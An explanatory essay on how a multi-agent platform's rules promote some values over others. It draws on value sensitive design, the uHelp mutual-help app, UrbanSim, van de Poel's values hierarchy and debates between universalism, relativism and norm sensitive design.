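# Whose values should a platform's rules promote? Value sensitive design of norms for multi-agent systems

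## How do a platform's rules come to promote some values over others?

In a multi-agent system, several independent actors, human or software, interact and affect one another. Examples include online marketplaces, discussion forums, ticketing services and apps through which neighbours help each other. Each has rules about who may join, who sees what, what members may do, and what happens to those who misbehave. Researchers call such rules norms. A norm permits, requires or forbids an action, often with a sanction. Every set of norms makes some outcomes more likely than others, and people care about those outcomes, so choosing norms also means choosing among values.

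Research on this subject draws on two traditions. One is value sensitive design, a method from human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) in which designers consider the values of the people a technology affects throughout the design process. The other is research on norms in multi-agent systems, where computer scientists traditionally wrote norms in a logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues use both in *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*. Their "online institutions" are communities of people and software agents in which only actions that comply with the rules have any effect. The two traditions disagree on who should write the rules. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) point out that in value sensitive design a human designer writes the norms by hand, outside the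 system. They would prefer that the software agents inside the system assess and negotiate the norms, using values that humans have given them.

### Values and value systems

Definitions of "value" vary a good deal. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, collect ten, mostly from social psychology, which describe values as beliefs, principles, conceptions or convictions. There is more agreement that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable, and that groups can hold them as well as individuals. The shortest definition, from value sensitive design, is enough here: a value is "what a person or group of people consider important in life", such as privacy, fairness or solidarity.

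Two people who both care about fairness can still disagree about what it amounts to in a particular case. This is a difference in value interpretation, the judgement of how far an action or option promotes or harms a value. They can also disagree about its weight, which is how much fairness matters relative to other things. A person's value system consists of their values, interpretations and weights.

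*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. They agree that three values matter: power (here, control over where one goes), tradition and safety. Each friend scores both options from 1 to 7 on each value, then divides a total weight of 1 among the values. The first friend gives the private car 7 for safety and the fourth gives it 1, so they interpret safety very differently.

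The second friend's example shows that changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the scores stay the same. This friend usually carpools and drives badly, and so scores car sharing higher on tradition and safety (5 against 3 on each) and the private car higher on power (6 against 2). With weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.2 each for power and tradition, the weighted sum is 4.4 for car sharing and 3.6 for the private car. With the same scores but the first friend's weights (0.4 for power, 0.4 for tradition and 0.2 for safety), the private car ranks higher, at 4.2 to 3.8.

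### Why rules do the steering

A firm that owns every robot in a warehouse can program them to behave as it likes. An open platform lacks that control because its members are often strangers who come and go, and some of the software agents on it belong to other people. Noriega and colleagues use the example of an imaginary railway ticketing service, Easyrider, where human passengers deal with software agents that belong to travel agencies. The railway cannot program the passengers or the agents, but it can set the terms on which they trade. This is why norms have been the traditional means of mediating the behaviour of collectives (Osman, 2025, *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*).

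Montes and colleagues hold that values reside in individuals, while norms apply to the system as a whole. Norms use reward and punishment to make some actions more likely than others. Unlike most lawmakers, a platform can also use its software to block an action. For example, a rule that nobody may rate a helper before the task is over needs no punishment if the rating button stays inactive until then.

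Many such rules take an if-then form. In *Empowering Users in Online Open Communities*, Osman, Chenu-Abente and colleagues (2021) write both personal rules ("if I am napping, hold my notifications") and community rules this way. In their design, community rules govern the shared space, but personal rules prevail on a person's own device. A community that forbids discrimination against women can therefore overrule a member who tries to exclude women from an activity, but the same member may still set a phone to ignore every request from a woman.

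Montes and colleagues argue that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with what a community's members value. Some people will object that certain acts, such as lying, are wrong whatever their consequences. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) leaves room for this view, since its test for a value can apply to the act as well as to its outcome. Either way, a rule's wording alone is not enough to determine which value it promotes, because the same rule can serve fairness in one community and damage it in another.

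### Three ways to build in a value

Written rules are only the most visible route. Noriega and colleagues distinguish three, and Easyrider supplies the examples.

- **A norm.** Passengers value flexibility, so a rule lets them buy or return tickets until five minutes before departure.
- **Something the interface makes possible**, which designers call an affordance. Ticket machines at the station also serve flexibility. They bring costs with them, since the railway may need devices to validate printed tickets and extra rules for their use, and it has to decide whether the gain is worth it.
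- **Information for users.** The railway wants more people to travel by train for environmental reasons, and it shows them banners about the benefits. Nobody's options change.

Information can affect behavior, even though it sounds like the weakest of these. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* reports an experiment covering 2,190 discussions in an online science community with 13 million subscribers. Announcements of the community's rules appeared in a random selection of the discussions. In those discussions, newcomers followed the rules more often and more newcomers joined in. This is good evidence that it matters whether people can see the rules. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of banners that praise trains, which are meant to change people's plans rather than how they treat each other.

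People who argue over a platform's values tend to look at its written rules, but a button or a default setting can matter as much.

### A mutual-help platform

uHelp is a mobile app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as collecting a child from school when a parent is stuck at work. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona built it with the help of a Catalan federation of single-parent families. Osman, Rosell and colleagues (2023), in *uHelp*, explain how it works. The requester describes the task and either sends the request to everyone who has the app or searches only their own social network. For a private search the requester sets a minimum level of trust and a maximum distance: friends, friends of friends, and so on.

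The app then passes the request from contact to contact, and sets the trust along a chain to the lowest trust between any two neighbours in it. If Ana trusts Ben at 0.9 and Ben trusts Carla at 0.6, Ana's trust in Carla counts as 0.6, and a request with a threshold of 0.7 never reaches Carla. Trust in each contact starts at "fair" and changes as requesters rate completed tasks from 1 (complete failure) to 7 (complete satisfaction).

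Poblet and Sierra (2020), in *Understanding Help as a Commons*, report on a two-month pilot with about 70 single-parent families, which grew to 267 members as parents brought in their contacts. Another 27 communities were active at the time. People were willing to join, but these figures don't measure whether the rules suited them. When the parents first tried the finished app, Osman and colleagues had to remind them how requests spread. The rules for spreading requests determine who hears that a member needs help, even if the member doesn't understand them.

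The app's designers also found that communities disagreed about what fairness meant. Osman and d'Inverno report that a community of single mothers defined it as balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. A community that supported older people found this definition contrary to its values, since older people mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. It instead defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers. Both communities valued fairness, but a rule enforcing the first definition would have been unfair by the second.

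Suppose a platform modelled on uHelp hosts two communities. One is a group of neighbours in a single town who lend each other ladders and mind each other's children. The other is a support group for patients with a serious illness, who drive one another to appointments and collect prescriptions. The platform needs rules for at least three things.

| What the rules must settle | Option | Values it favours | Who bears the cost |
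|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a request | Every member of the community | Speed, inclusion | Members whose requests reveal something private |
| | Only sufficiently trusted contacts | Privacy, safety | Newcomers with few contacts |
| Whether requesters rate helpers | Yes | Safety, reliability | Helpers who have a bad day |
| | No | Solidarity, equal standing | Requesters who must rely on a stranger |
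| Whether a member may decline without penalty | Yes | Autonomy | The few who end up doing most of the work |
| | No | Reciprocity | Members too ill or too busy to help |

A rule about who sees a request for help can favour one value over another. A request to borrow a ladder can safely go to the whole town, but a patient who asks for three lifts to hospital in a week reveals to every reader that the illness has got worse. Restricting the audience protects that patient's privacy, but it also means that someone who joined yesterday and knows nobody may reach no one. Communities can even differ over what privacy requires. Osman and colleagues note that a group that sends visitors to older people at home may find it crucial to have the visitors' identity numbers, while a group that organises political activities may regard the same demand as a blatant breach of privacy. Rules about the audience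 can also promote other values, such as diversity. In *Leveraging Diversity in Online Interactions*, Osman, Rosell i Gui and Sierra (2023) wrote norms intended to diversify who receives a request, and ran pilots at several universities. They report relative success in the diversity of the people selected, and high user satisfaction.

Ratings affect the two communities differently for another reason. In uHelp, a helper with low ratings receives fewer requests and, as Poblet and Sierra acknowledge, may end up ostracised in practice. A parent about to hand a child to a friend of a friend has good reason to want this. In the patients' group, the same mechanism works against a volunteer who cancelled twice because of a relapse. uHelp keeps trust scores private, which spares that volunteer public shame but does not prevent the loss of requests.

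Nobody on uHelp has to volunteer, but a rule can still penalise members who decline often enough, even if it doesn't mention declining. Poblet and Sierra give the example of a rule that a community might adopt, under which members who have received help more than five times in three months without volunteering once may make only one request a month. Neighbours could well see this as ordinary give and take. But a patient in the middle of treatment would reach the limit within weeks and lose access to help when they needed it most.

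### Leaving the default in place

A platform favors some values over others even if its operator writes no rules or keeps the software's default settings. If requests are unlimited, people who ask often benefit and the most willing helpers do most of the work. If someone has set trust in every new contact to "fair" by default, any requester who demands more than "fair" excludes everyone who has yet to earn a rating. Osman and colleagues show that in the architecture they propose, nothing can happen in a community without norms, because the software acts only when a norm calls for it. On an ordinary platform, the programmers have already written the first rules into the code, even if the platform appears to run without any.

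Letting members choose for themselves is probably the closest a platform's rules can come to neutrality between values. uHelp partly does this, since each requester picks an audience and each member decides who may see their phone number. Yet this favours autonomy over other values, such as inclusion, and it works best for members who understand the settings. Newcomers who would like to be asked to help also have no control over whether a requester includes them.

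People disagree about what counts as embedding a value in a system. Noriega and colleagues adopt the view that designers embed a value only if they have deliberately addressed it, so an unexamined default embeds nothing. The default still has effects that suit some members' values better than others', and in that sense no set of rules is neutral. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because many rules favour a value that nobody opposes. For example, when a requester cancels, uHelp notifies the people it had asked, and it is hard to imagine either community objecting.

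### Three separate questions

If the patients object to the limit on requests, their complaint could mean that reciprocity is the wrong value to promote among people who are ill. The complaint would then be about which values the rules should promote.

A complaint about a platform's values could also be a complaint about who chose them. The people who might choose include the platform's owner (whoever commissions and operates it), its engineers, its members, and people who never use it but are affected by it, such as patients' families. The uHelp team learned from design meetings with potential users that fairness mattered, but in its work with doctors and firefighters, the institutions supplied the values.

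Or the patients may accept both the values and the procedure, but object that one rule now binds two groups who understand fairness differently. This objection raises the question of whether to represent disagreement by looking for a single compromise or by keeping several value systems side by side. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, describing a society by a set of value systems and assigning each member to one of them.

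Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If 200 neighbours and 40 patients vote together on the limit, the members make the decision, but the rule for both communities will probably reflect the neighbours' idea of fairness. An owner who consults nobody could still give each community a rule that suits it.

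## Whose values does value sensitive design consult?

An owner who consults nobody will only by luck end up with rules that suit every community. Value sensitive design is the best-known attempt to replace that luck with a procedure. Friedman, Kahn and Borning gave the first full account of it in *Value Sensitive Design* (2003). They divide the people designers should consider into direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are all the other people its use affects.

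Designers tend to forget people who never use the product. Computerised medical records, for example, often suited the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who used them, but their designers paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

### The three investigations

The method consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and designers move back and forth between them.

In a conceptual investigation, which is mostly desk work, the designers work out whom a proposed system will affect, what each group stands to gain or lose, and which values are involved. They also define those values, because a vague definition can send a project in the wrong direction. Friedman and colleagues, for example, define trust as something people have when they are vulnerable to harm from others but believe that those others would not harm them, even though they could. An American expert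 report on computer security had used the same word for systems that are secure and reliable. A team that built uHelp on the security definition would encrypt the messages and keep the servers running, but would have no particular reason to ask whether a parent feels safe handing a child to a friend of a friend. The investigation produces a list of stakeholders, a provisional list of defined values, and some idea of where the values will clash.

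Empirical investigations test these lists on people through interviews, surveys, experiments and observation. Designers want to know how people understand a value, what they give up for it, and whether they act as they say they do. Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", since people often can't put their concepts into words. They suggest asking about a concrete situation and then asking "Why?" more than once. For example, an older person asked about a home video system might say that the family may know when visitors come, but not who they are. Asked why, they might say that a new friend is none of the family's business. The first answer shows a conflict between the family's wish for reassurance and the person's wish to control information, and the second explains what privacy means to this person.

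In a technical investigation, designers study the technology itself. They may examine how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value. For instance, blurring the images on a video link between offices protects privacy, while a sharp picture lets colleagues see who is in. Or they may build a new mechanism to support a value they have already identified.

An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, shows how value sensitive design's conceptual, technical and empirical investigations fit together. The team first defined informed consent by five criteria from the literature on research ethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then used them to examine how two browsers had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but by default they still accepted every cookie without notifying new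 users. So the team redesigned a third browser, Mozilla, adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with details a click away. While evaluating this work, the team realised that constant requests for consent can wear people down until they accept or decline without thinking. This evidence about users led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent.

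The team, rather than users, chose informed consent as the value to work on, though. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to start from a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to their work and interests, and the team started from a value that interested it. In a project like this, consultation affects how a system serves a value more than which value it serves.

### UrbanSim and the values left to users

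Value sensitive design has a way to limit the influence of designers' own preferences. The Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington, on its page *About VSD*, distinguishes designers' values, which are whatever the people building the system care about; explicitly supported values, to which they have openly committed the system; and stakeholders' values, which matter to some of the people involved but not necessarily to all. A designer who loves cycling can therefore build a model of a city without committing the model to promoting cycling.

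The main example is UrbanSim, a large simulation of how a city region develops over twenty years or more. By 2003 its team had applied it to the regions around Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston. Planners give it a scenario, such as a new railway line or a limit on urban expansion, and it models where households, businesses and property developers go, how people travel and what happens to the environment. To test the model, the team started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield and ran it forward to 1994. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of jobs was 0.917, within a radius of one grid cell (150 metres).

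People who argue about land use want very different things. Friedman and colleagues mention affordable housing, open space, room for business, short commutes, property rights and minimal government intervention, among others. The team did not try to rank these. It committed UrbanSim to three values of its own:

- **Fairness**, in the sense of freedom from bias. The simulation should not discriminate unfairly against any group, or privilege one form of transport or one policy.
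- **Accountability.** People should be able to check that the simulation reflects their values, and to judge how far to believe its output.
- **Democracy.** The simulation should support public debate and decision-making. The team took this to mean that it should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholders' values in advance.

To put this into practice, the team built a web interface with a large collection of economic, environmental and social indicators. These include the area of rural land that turns urban each year and the shares of travel by car, public transport, bicycle and foot. Users pick the indicators that matter to them, so a developer and a conservationist can look at different results for the same scenario. To be accountable, the team published its source code, bug reports and plans. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red whenever the software failed a test, and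 the project's website showed a copy of it.

These commitments also affected the engineering. Modelling walking required a much finer spatial grid than modelling cars. Friedman and colleagues justify the extra work by arguing that leaving walking out would have privileged other forms of transport, and that walkable neighbourhoods mattered to a significant number of stakeholders.

The division between supported and contested values has a sensible basis, but the supported values are not neutral among all the parties. The three supported values mostly concern how the debate proceeds, so someone who wants more roads and someone who wants fewer both have reason to prefer a model that nobody has rigged. But minimal government intervention is on the team's own list of contested values, and a person who thinks that only landowners should decide what to build has little use for a tool that helps the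 public decide, however unbiased it is.

The team also decides which indicators are available. Loss of coherent community was one of the worries behind the project, but it is much harder to measure than acres of farmland, and a value without an indicator is left out of the comparison. The team knew that new values would emerge, and designed the software so that programmers could add indicators quickly. Somebody still has to decide which additions are worth the work. If the test is whether a value matters to a significant number of people, indicators for values that only a few people hold will be added last.

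A platform's owner has a harder problem than the UrbanSim team. UrbanSim informs a decision that other people make later, so it can display everyone's indicators side by side. But a limit on monthly requests for help either applies to a member or doesn't. The owner could copy part of UrbanSim's arrangement by committing the platform to a few values and letting each community settle the rest. Even then, the owner would have to say what a supported value such as fairness means, which is what the single mothers and the older people's group on uHelp disagreed about. I would still prefer to have this division, because it forces designers to state their commitments where others can object to them.

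### From a value to a rule

"Privacy" is too general for a programmer to implement. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool van de Poel first proposed in 2013 for making such values specific. It has values at the top, then norms, which state what respecting a value involves in a particular context, and then design requirements, which designers can build and check. Van de Poel's norms are broader than a platform's enforceable rules, most of which would be design requirements in this hierarchy.

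Designers must also decide what the value means, because different conceptions lead to different requirements. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. They apply similarly to the patients' group on the mutual-help platform when a member needs a lift to hospital.

| Conception of privacy | Norm for the patients' group | Requirement for the app |
|---|---|---|
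| Secrecy: others do not know | Collect as little as possible about members' health | The request form has no field for the reason, and the app deletes old requests |
| Control: members decide who knows what | Members choose who learns of each need | Each request has an audience setting that the member can change |
| Contextual integrity: information stays where sharing it is appropriate | News of an illness stays among the people helping with it | Only the group's volunteer drivers see requests for lifts |

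A norm belongs under a value only if following it is a suitable response to that value, and the norms under a value should together be a sufficient response to it. In the chain for contextual integrity, a single norm is not enough, because frequent requests can reveal as much to a driver as to the whole community. The designers might add a norm that nobody should be able to infer a member's health from past requests, and a requirement that the app hide those requests from drivers.

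Safety creates a conflict here, since a driver may need to know that the passenger uses a wheelchair. One of van de Poel's strategies for such conflicts is respecification, which means looking for another adequate way to specify the values so that the requirements no longer conflict. The form could ask what the driver must bring or be able to do, without asking for a diagnosis.

Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for. For example, the rule that allows frequent recipients of help only one request a month is meant to get members to volunteer, which serves the value of reciprocity. Once this chain is written down, the patients can say whether they reject the value, the norm or only the number of requests allowed. People may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. The neighbours might exempt sick members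 out of compassion, while the patients might see the exemption as a matter of equal standing.

Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop with van de Poel, discusses inviting representatives of all interest groups to fill in the hierarchy, but this takes a lot of labour. Alternatively, a smaller group can do the work and keep a proper record, perhaps as a living document online. Outsiders can then follow the group's reasoning, though a record alone doesn't let them take part in it.

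### When a few people object

The hierarchy doesn't show designers what to do when stakeholders want different features. A simple technique for this is "value dams and flows", which van de Poel credits to Miller and colleagues (2007). A value flow is a feature that most or all stakeholders want, and designers should usually include it. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it even if few people object.

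Suppose 180 of the platform's 240 members would like each profile to show how often that person has asked for help. Eight patients object strongly, because the number would reveal how ill they are. The feature would easily win a vote, but under this technique it counts as a dam, so the designers leave it out. That seems the right result, because it spares the eight a serious harm at the expense of a mild convenience for the majority.

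Ratings are more difficult because if strong objections from a few ill volunteers block them, parents have to trust strangers with less information. The technique works best when leaving a feature out is harmless, and on a platform it often isn't. Treating each community separately would help, since the neighbours could keep ratings even if the patients did without them.

Designers must also decide how many objectors are enough, how strongly they must object, and whether their reasons count. Van de Poel warns against accepting stakeholders' values uncritically, since some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. A member who strongly objects to receiving requests from immigrants should not be able to block those requests. But to dismiss that objection, designers need a moral standard that they did not get from the consultation. Van de Poel suggests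 setting the standard through collective deliberation, rather than leaving it to designers or their clients alone.

### The boundary problem

A value dam can protect only people whose objections reach the designers. On a mutual-help platform, the people affected include a child collected from school by a near-stranger, a patient's relatives, and a neighbour without a smartphone who used to hear over the fence when someone needed help. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs every human being might count as an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, they give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. They recommend advocates for people who may be unable to speak for themselves, such as young children.

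Some evidence suggests that consulting indirect stakeholders changes what a design team finds. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues studied whether a large screen with a live view of a plaza could give office workers some of the benefits of a window. People crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it, so the team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. In preliminary results, the people in the plaza also worried more about the display of their images than the office workers did, so a team that asked only the office workers would have underestimated the objection.

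The people in the plaza were easy to notice because they appeared in the picture, but other groups are harder to notice. The rule of thumb requires designers to estimate how strongly a system affects a group before they have spoken to anyone in it, so their estimates will probably be worst for the people they know least about.

*Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, by leading practitioners of the method (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), reports the conclusions of a meeting of 41 researchers. One chapter acknowledges that the method's theory and projects had not directly addressed power. It adds that many projects had relied on the assumption that the research team's practices, an organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. The chapter also notes that in social research generally, researchers decide which stakeholders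 are heard, in what order and how.

Some tools help a design team notice whom it has missed. The Value Sensitive Design Lab offers "stakeholder tokens", which designers use to identify direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders and the relations among them. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* proposes adding boundary critique, which means openly questioning who and what a project takes into account. Either tool may lead the team to change whom it considers, but the team usually still makes that decision.

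People who were not consulted may learn of a design only when it affects them. Correljé, Cuppen and colleagues, writing about shale gas, note that discussions of public resistance often ignore the values behind it, and they propose starting the redesign from those values. Software is easier to redesign than a gas well, and Friedman and colleagues advise building it flexibly because unforeseen values often emerge after release. This flexibility helps only if the platform's owner hears about the problem. A school that sees unfamiliar adults collecting its pupils has no account on the platform, so the owner would need to give non-members a way to complain.

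### An application: recognition on Alkemio

*Human Connection as the Design Goal* (Verwijs, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies value sensitive design to Alkemio, a platform with many communities where people from different organisations collaborate. Alkemio has no formal system of reputation (showing past behaviour so that strangers can judge whom to trust) or recognition (acknowledging what people contribute), and its staff knew they could design one badly. The same signal may mean a lot in one community and nothing in another.

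Verwijs drew up a list of thirteen values from the literature, then interviewed three facilitators of collaborations, three contributors to Alkemio and three contributors to other platforms, including Wikipedia and a platform for gig work. Verwijs asked them about their experiences of trust and acknowledgement rather than directly about values. Reciprocity, benevolence and integrity did not come up in the interviews, so Verwijs removed them from the list. Verwijs also added respect, mainly because of two experienced contributors who gave little attention to formal metrics and judged people by how they treated others and took criticism.

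Verwijs then built a hierarchy for each of the eleven remaining values. This produced 48 design requirements, or 28 once overlapping ones were merged. All the direct conflicts involved the requirement that members may hide any part of their profile. A focus group of three Alkemio contributors, two of whom had already been interviewed, discussed how to resolve them. They were content for a profile to show past collaborations unless the member removed them. Written feedback was more sensitive, because a single bad review could do lasting damage. The solution was to keep feedback permanently on record but let the person it was about decide whether to display it.

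Five principles came out of this work:

- The platform should show who has worked with whom, so that strangers can find a contact whom they both trust.
- Recognition should come from other people, with no automatic badges or points.
- Information should be visible by default, and members should be free to hide it.
- The platform should provide tools and leave choices to its members, without rankings or pressure to take part.
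- Respect matters greatly, but software can do little to secure it, so everyday conduct is mainly the responsibility of community leaders.

Respect is on the list because of the interviews, and the participants' dislike of activity tracking explains much of the second and fourth principles. It is less clear that reciprocity should have been dropped. The Wikipedia contributors expected nothing in return for their work, and Verwijs reasons that people who collaborate as part of a job already get paid for it. Neither reason applies to the single mothers on uHelp, who defined fairness as balanced give and take, so a list of values from one kind of platform is a poor guide to the values of another.

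The third principle is also hard to reconcile with Verwijs's own discussion of privacy, which makes protection the default. One member of the focus group warned that "the privacy of people who are not paying attention is not protected". Verwijs also notes that letting members hide bad feedback makes them less accountable.

Verwijs treats the facilitators as the indirect stakeholders because they work in the field that the platform serves, which raises the boundary problem again. The facilitators are useful informants, but some of them use such platforms themselves, and Friedman and colleagues meant people who are affected by a system without using it. On a platform for tackling societal problems, that would include people living with those problems, and none of the three groups of interviewees represents them. Verwijs also didn't sample by community, so the interviews can't show how much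 Alkemio's own communities differ. They do suggest that context matters, since the gig worker, whose income depended on ratings, cared more about formal reputation than the Wikipedia contributors did.

Verwijs describes the study as exploratory and did not test the proposed features with users. The wider field has the same gap. In their 2021 report, Friedman and colleagues explain that early projects aimed to prove that designers could take account of values at all, and that the harder task now is to learn how to do it well and what difference it makes. They suggest collecting cases of failure as well as success.

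## Are there values that every community should be held to?

A design team that refuses to let a member block requests from immigrants is applying a moral standard that did not come from its interviews and surveys. Refusing is harder when a whole community asks for the same thing. Suppose the 200 neighbours on the mutual-help platform vote, 170 to 30, to keep out families from a new refugee hostel in their town. The majority sincerely value a close-knit group whose members have known each other for years, and they followed the group's own voting rules. The platform's owner has to decide whether to allow the rule.

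Four positions in moral philosophy bear on this question. Universalists hold that some values bind everyone, so a community can be wrong about how to treat people even if all its members agree. Relativists hold that each community's own values settle what is right for it. Value pluralists hold that several values matter, that they conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct in every case. Proceduralists would rather seek agreement on a fair way of choosing values than on the values themselves. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a universalist who believes that privacy and safety matter to everyone can also be a pluralist and believe that neither always comes first.

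A relativist would say that the rule is right for the neighbours and that outsiders have no standing to object. This view appeals to humility, since people who were sure of their own values have done a great deal of harm by imposing them on others. But "nobody should impose values on another community" is itself a value applied to everyone, and an owner whose culture approves of imposing values would have no relativist reason to respect it. A relativist also has to say who belongs to the community. The hostel families live in the same town, and 30 members voted to admit them. Treating the other 170 as the community whose values count decides the dispute in their favour before anyone has argued it.

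### A list of values for everyone

Friedman, Kahn and Borning based value sensitive design partly on the claim that "certain values are universally held", although cultures express them differently. They present this as a finding of psychology and anthropology. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn argued that human welfare and the ownership of property are universal values. They did not claim that every value is universal. Some cultures, for example, prize cooperation and others competition. They accepted that when such values matter to a design, the system may suit only one culture unless its designers make it adaptable.

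They also distinguished what people owe one another from what merely makes someone a better person. People have a duty not to deceive others on purpose, while warmth and friendliness are admirable but optional. Designers must therefore attend to the obligations and may attend to the rest. A platform's owner could apply this by requiring every community to tell members truthfully who will see a request, while letting each one decide how sociable to be.

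The qualification about cultural expression is a problem for the universalist. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023), in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?*, cite work on medical ethics in China, where good practice can mean seeking the whole family's consent, and relatives often learn of a terminal diagnosis while the patient does not. A universalist could call this respect for autonomy, with the family making the decision. But if hiding a diagnosis from a patient counts as respecting autonomy, it is hard to think of an arrangement that wouldn't, and the claim that everyone values autonomy no longer rules anything out. If it does not count, fewer people value autonomy than the universalist supposed. The patients' group would face this problem if a daughter asked to see every request her father made.

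Friedman and Kahn also published a list of twelve values that often arise in the design of computer systems, including privacy, trust and autonomy, and less obvious ones such as calmness and environmental sustainability. In *Values as Lived Experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) objected that such a list gives extra standing to values that researchers in human-computer interaction already study. A researcher who arrives with the list may also miss what stakeholders care about. They would start from the stakeholders' own experience instead. The uHelp communities lend their argument some support, because neither reciprocity nor solidarity is on the list, and the single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take.

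In the 2021 report by Friedman and colleagues, Ian King and Annuska Zolyomi reply that the list was only a set of examples and was never presented as canonical. They also ask who would have the moral authority to draw up a canonical one. In 2011, Burmeister, Weckert and Williamson had already proposed adding freedom to the list, after a study of older people in Australia. A list that grows as researchers study new groups makes a good checklist, but it only records what they have found people caring about so far, so it can't establish that the neighbours must care about anything on it.

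Borning, one of the method's founders, later argued for more modest claims. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller suggested that overclaiming had put people off using the method. They also warned that belief in universal values has sometimes led one group to see itself as the keeper of those values, with a duty to impose them on others. They recommended that value sensitive design take no general position on whether values are universal, and that each project defend its own position. They would keep lists of values as prompts, since a hurried team may overlook more without one, but would say who wrote them, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. They also recommended that researchers describe their own backgrounds and values rather than write as a disembodied "we".

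This is good advice for researchers writing up a project. The platform's owner can be just as candid but can't avoid taking a position, because if the owner declines, the neighbours' vote stands.

### Western bias and norm sensitive design

Martin and colleagues go further than Borning and Muller. They argue that value sensitive design as a whole reflects Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They see this bias in which values designers list, in how designers interpret them, and in the assumption that values guide what people do.

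Martin and colleagues use an example from David Saab to discuss the choice of values. An American designer might let each user personalise an information system and keep some information private. Users in Guatemala or Singapore, Saab suggests, would care more about a single interface that helps the group work in harmony. Martin and colleagues also cite the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. It collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories, and people in countries culturally closer to the United States answered more like Americans.

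That is strong evidence that people in different places rank moral considerations differently, but not that any society is indifferent to human welfare. Saab also acknowledged that his model needed more testing. The paper offers even weaker evidence when it repeats a claim that the word "justice" does not exist in Chinese. Modern Chinese has words that translators routinely render as "justice", and people can care about something without having a single word for it.

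Their evidence about behaviour is more of a problem for designers. In one experiment, seminary students who were late for a talk mostly walked past a person in distress, even when the talk was about the Good Samaritan. People tend to think of their health when a medical check-up is far off, but of the discomfort when it is soon. Values also predict behaviour less well in some cultures than in others. A team that interviews members about solidarity may therefore learn little about who will drive a patient to hospital.

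The proposed remedy is norm sensitive design, where "norms" mostly means a group's shared customs rather than a platform's written rules. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design?*, offered it as an alternative to value sensitive design, but by 2023 Martin and colleagues described it as a complement. They borrow a distinction between tight cultures, which have many customs and enforce them strictly, and loose cultures, which have fewer and enforce them less strictly. Singapore and Brazil both count as collectivist, but Singapore is tight and Brazil is loose, so a survey of values alone could make them look more alike than they are.

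Designers would put prototypes into real settings early and watch what people do, because people are poor at explaining their own behaviour. Before adding a penalty for members who never volunteer, the owner of the mutual-help platform would check whether neighbours already shame people into helping. If they do, the penalty may cause resentment without getting many more people to volunteer.

Designers could also correct "pluralistic ignorance", which occurs when people misjudge what others do or think. Researchers have used this approach against binge drinking among students. Some of the 170 neighbours may have voted against the hostel families only because they assumed everyone else wanted to. Publishing the results of an anonymous poll might change the vote without the owner intervening.

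But if the poll shows that the neighbours want to exclude the families, norm sensitive design offers no reason to stop them, because excluding outsiders can be a custom as easily as a value. One of Martin and colleagues' five questions for designers is when changing a society's customs becomes an overreach, but they don't answer it. Their own everyday examples of value sensitive design show why an answer matters, since they include benches that stop homeless people from lying down. Such a bench may suit the habits of the residents who want it, but those habits don't settle whether the town should install it.

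The article's main illustration, the 2021 crowd crush at the Astroworld music festival, also doesn't quite fit its thesis. Ten people died in a section where metal barriers let people keep entering but made it hard to leave. Martin and colleagues point out that physicists can model such crowds whatever the culture, beliefs or values of the people in them. But that makes it a case about crowd density, and we can learn little from it about how customs differ between groups. Martin and colleagues call for research on whether norm sensitive design works, especially across cultures.

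### What people value and what is worth valuing

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design has no method for telling moral values from the "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. Anders Albrechtslund had already argued in 2007 that without a commitment to some ethical theory, designers could use the method to support the values of Nazism. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a later paper on assistive technology for older adults, repeats the criticism.

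Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, explain that inferring what people ought to value from what they do value commits the naturalistic fallacy. Even if every society valued something, that would not show that people should value it. The same reasoning applies to the critics, because the Moral Machine's evidence of disagreement does not show that no answer is better than another. Jacobs and Huldtgren still want designers to listen to stakeholders, who may know which values are at stake and how to trade them off, but they think the justification for a decision has to come from ethical theory.

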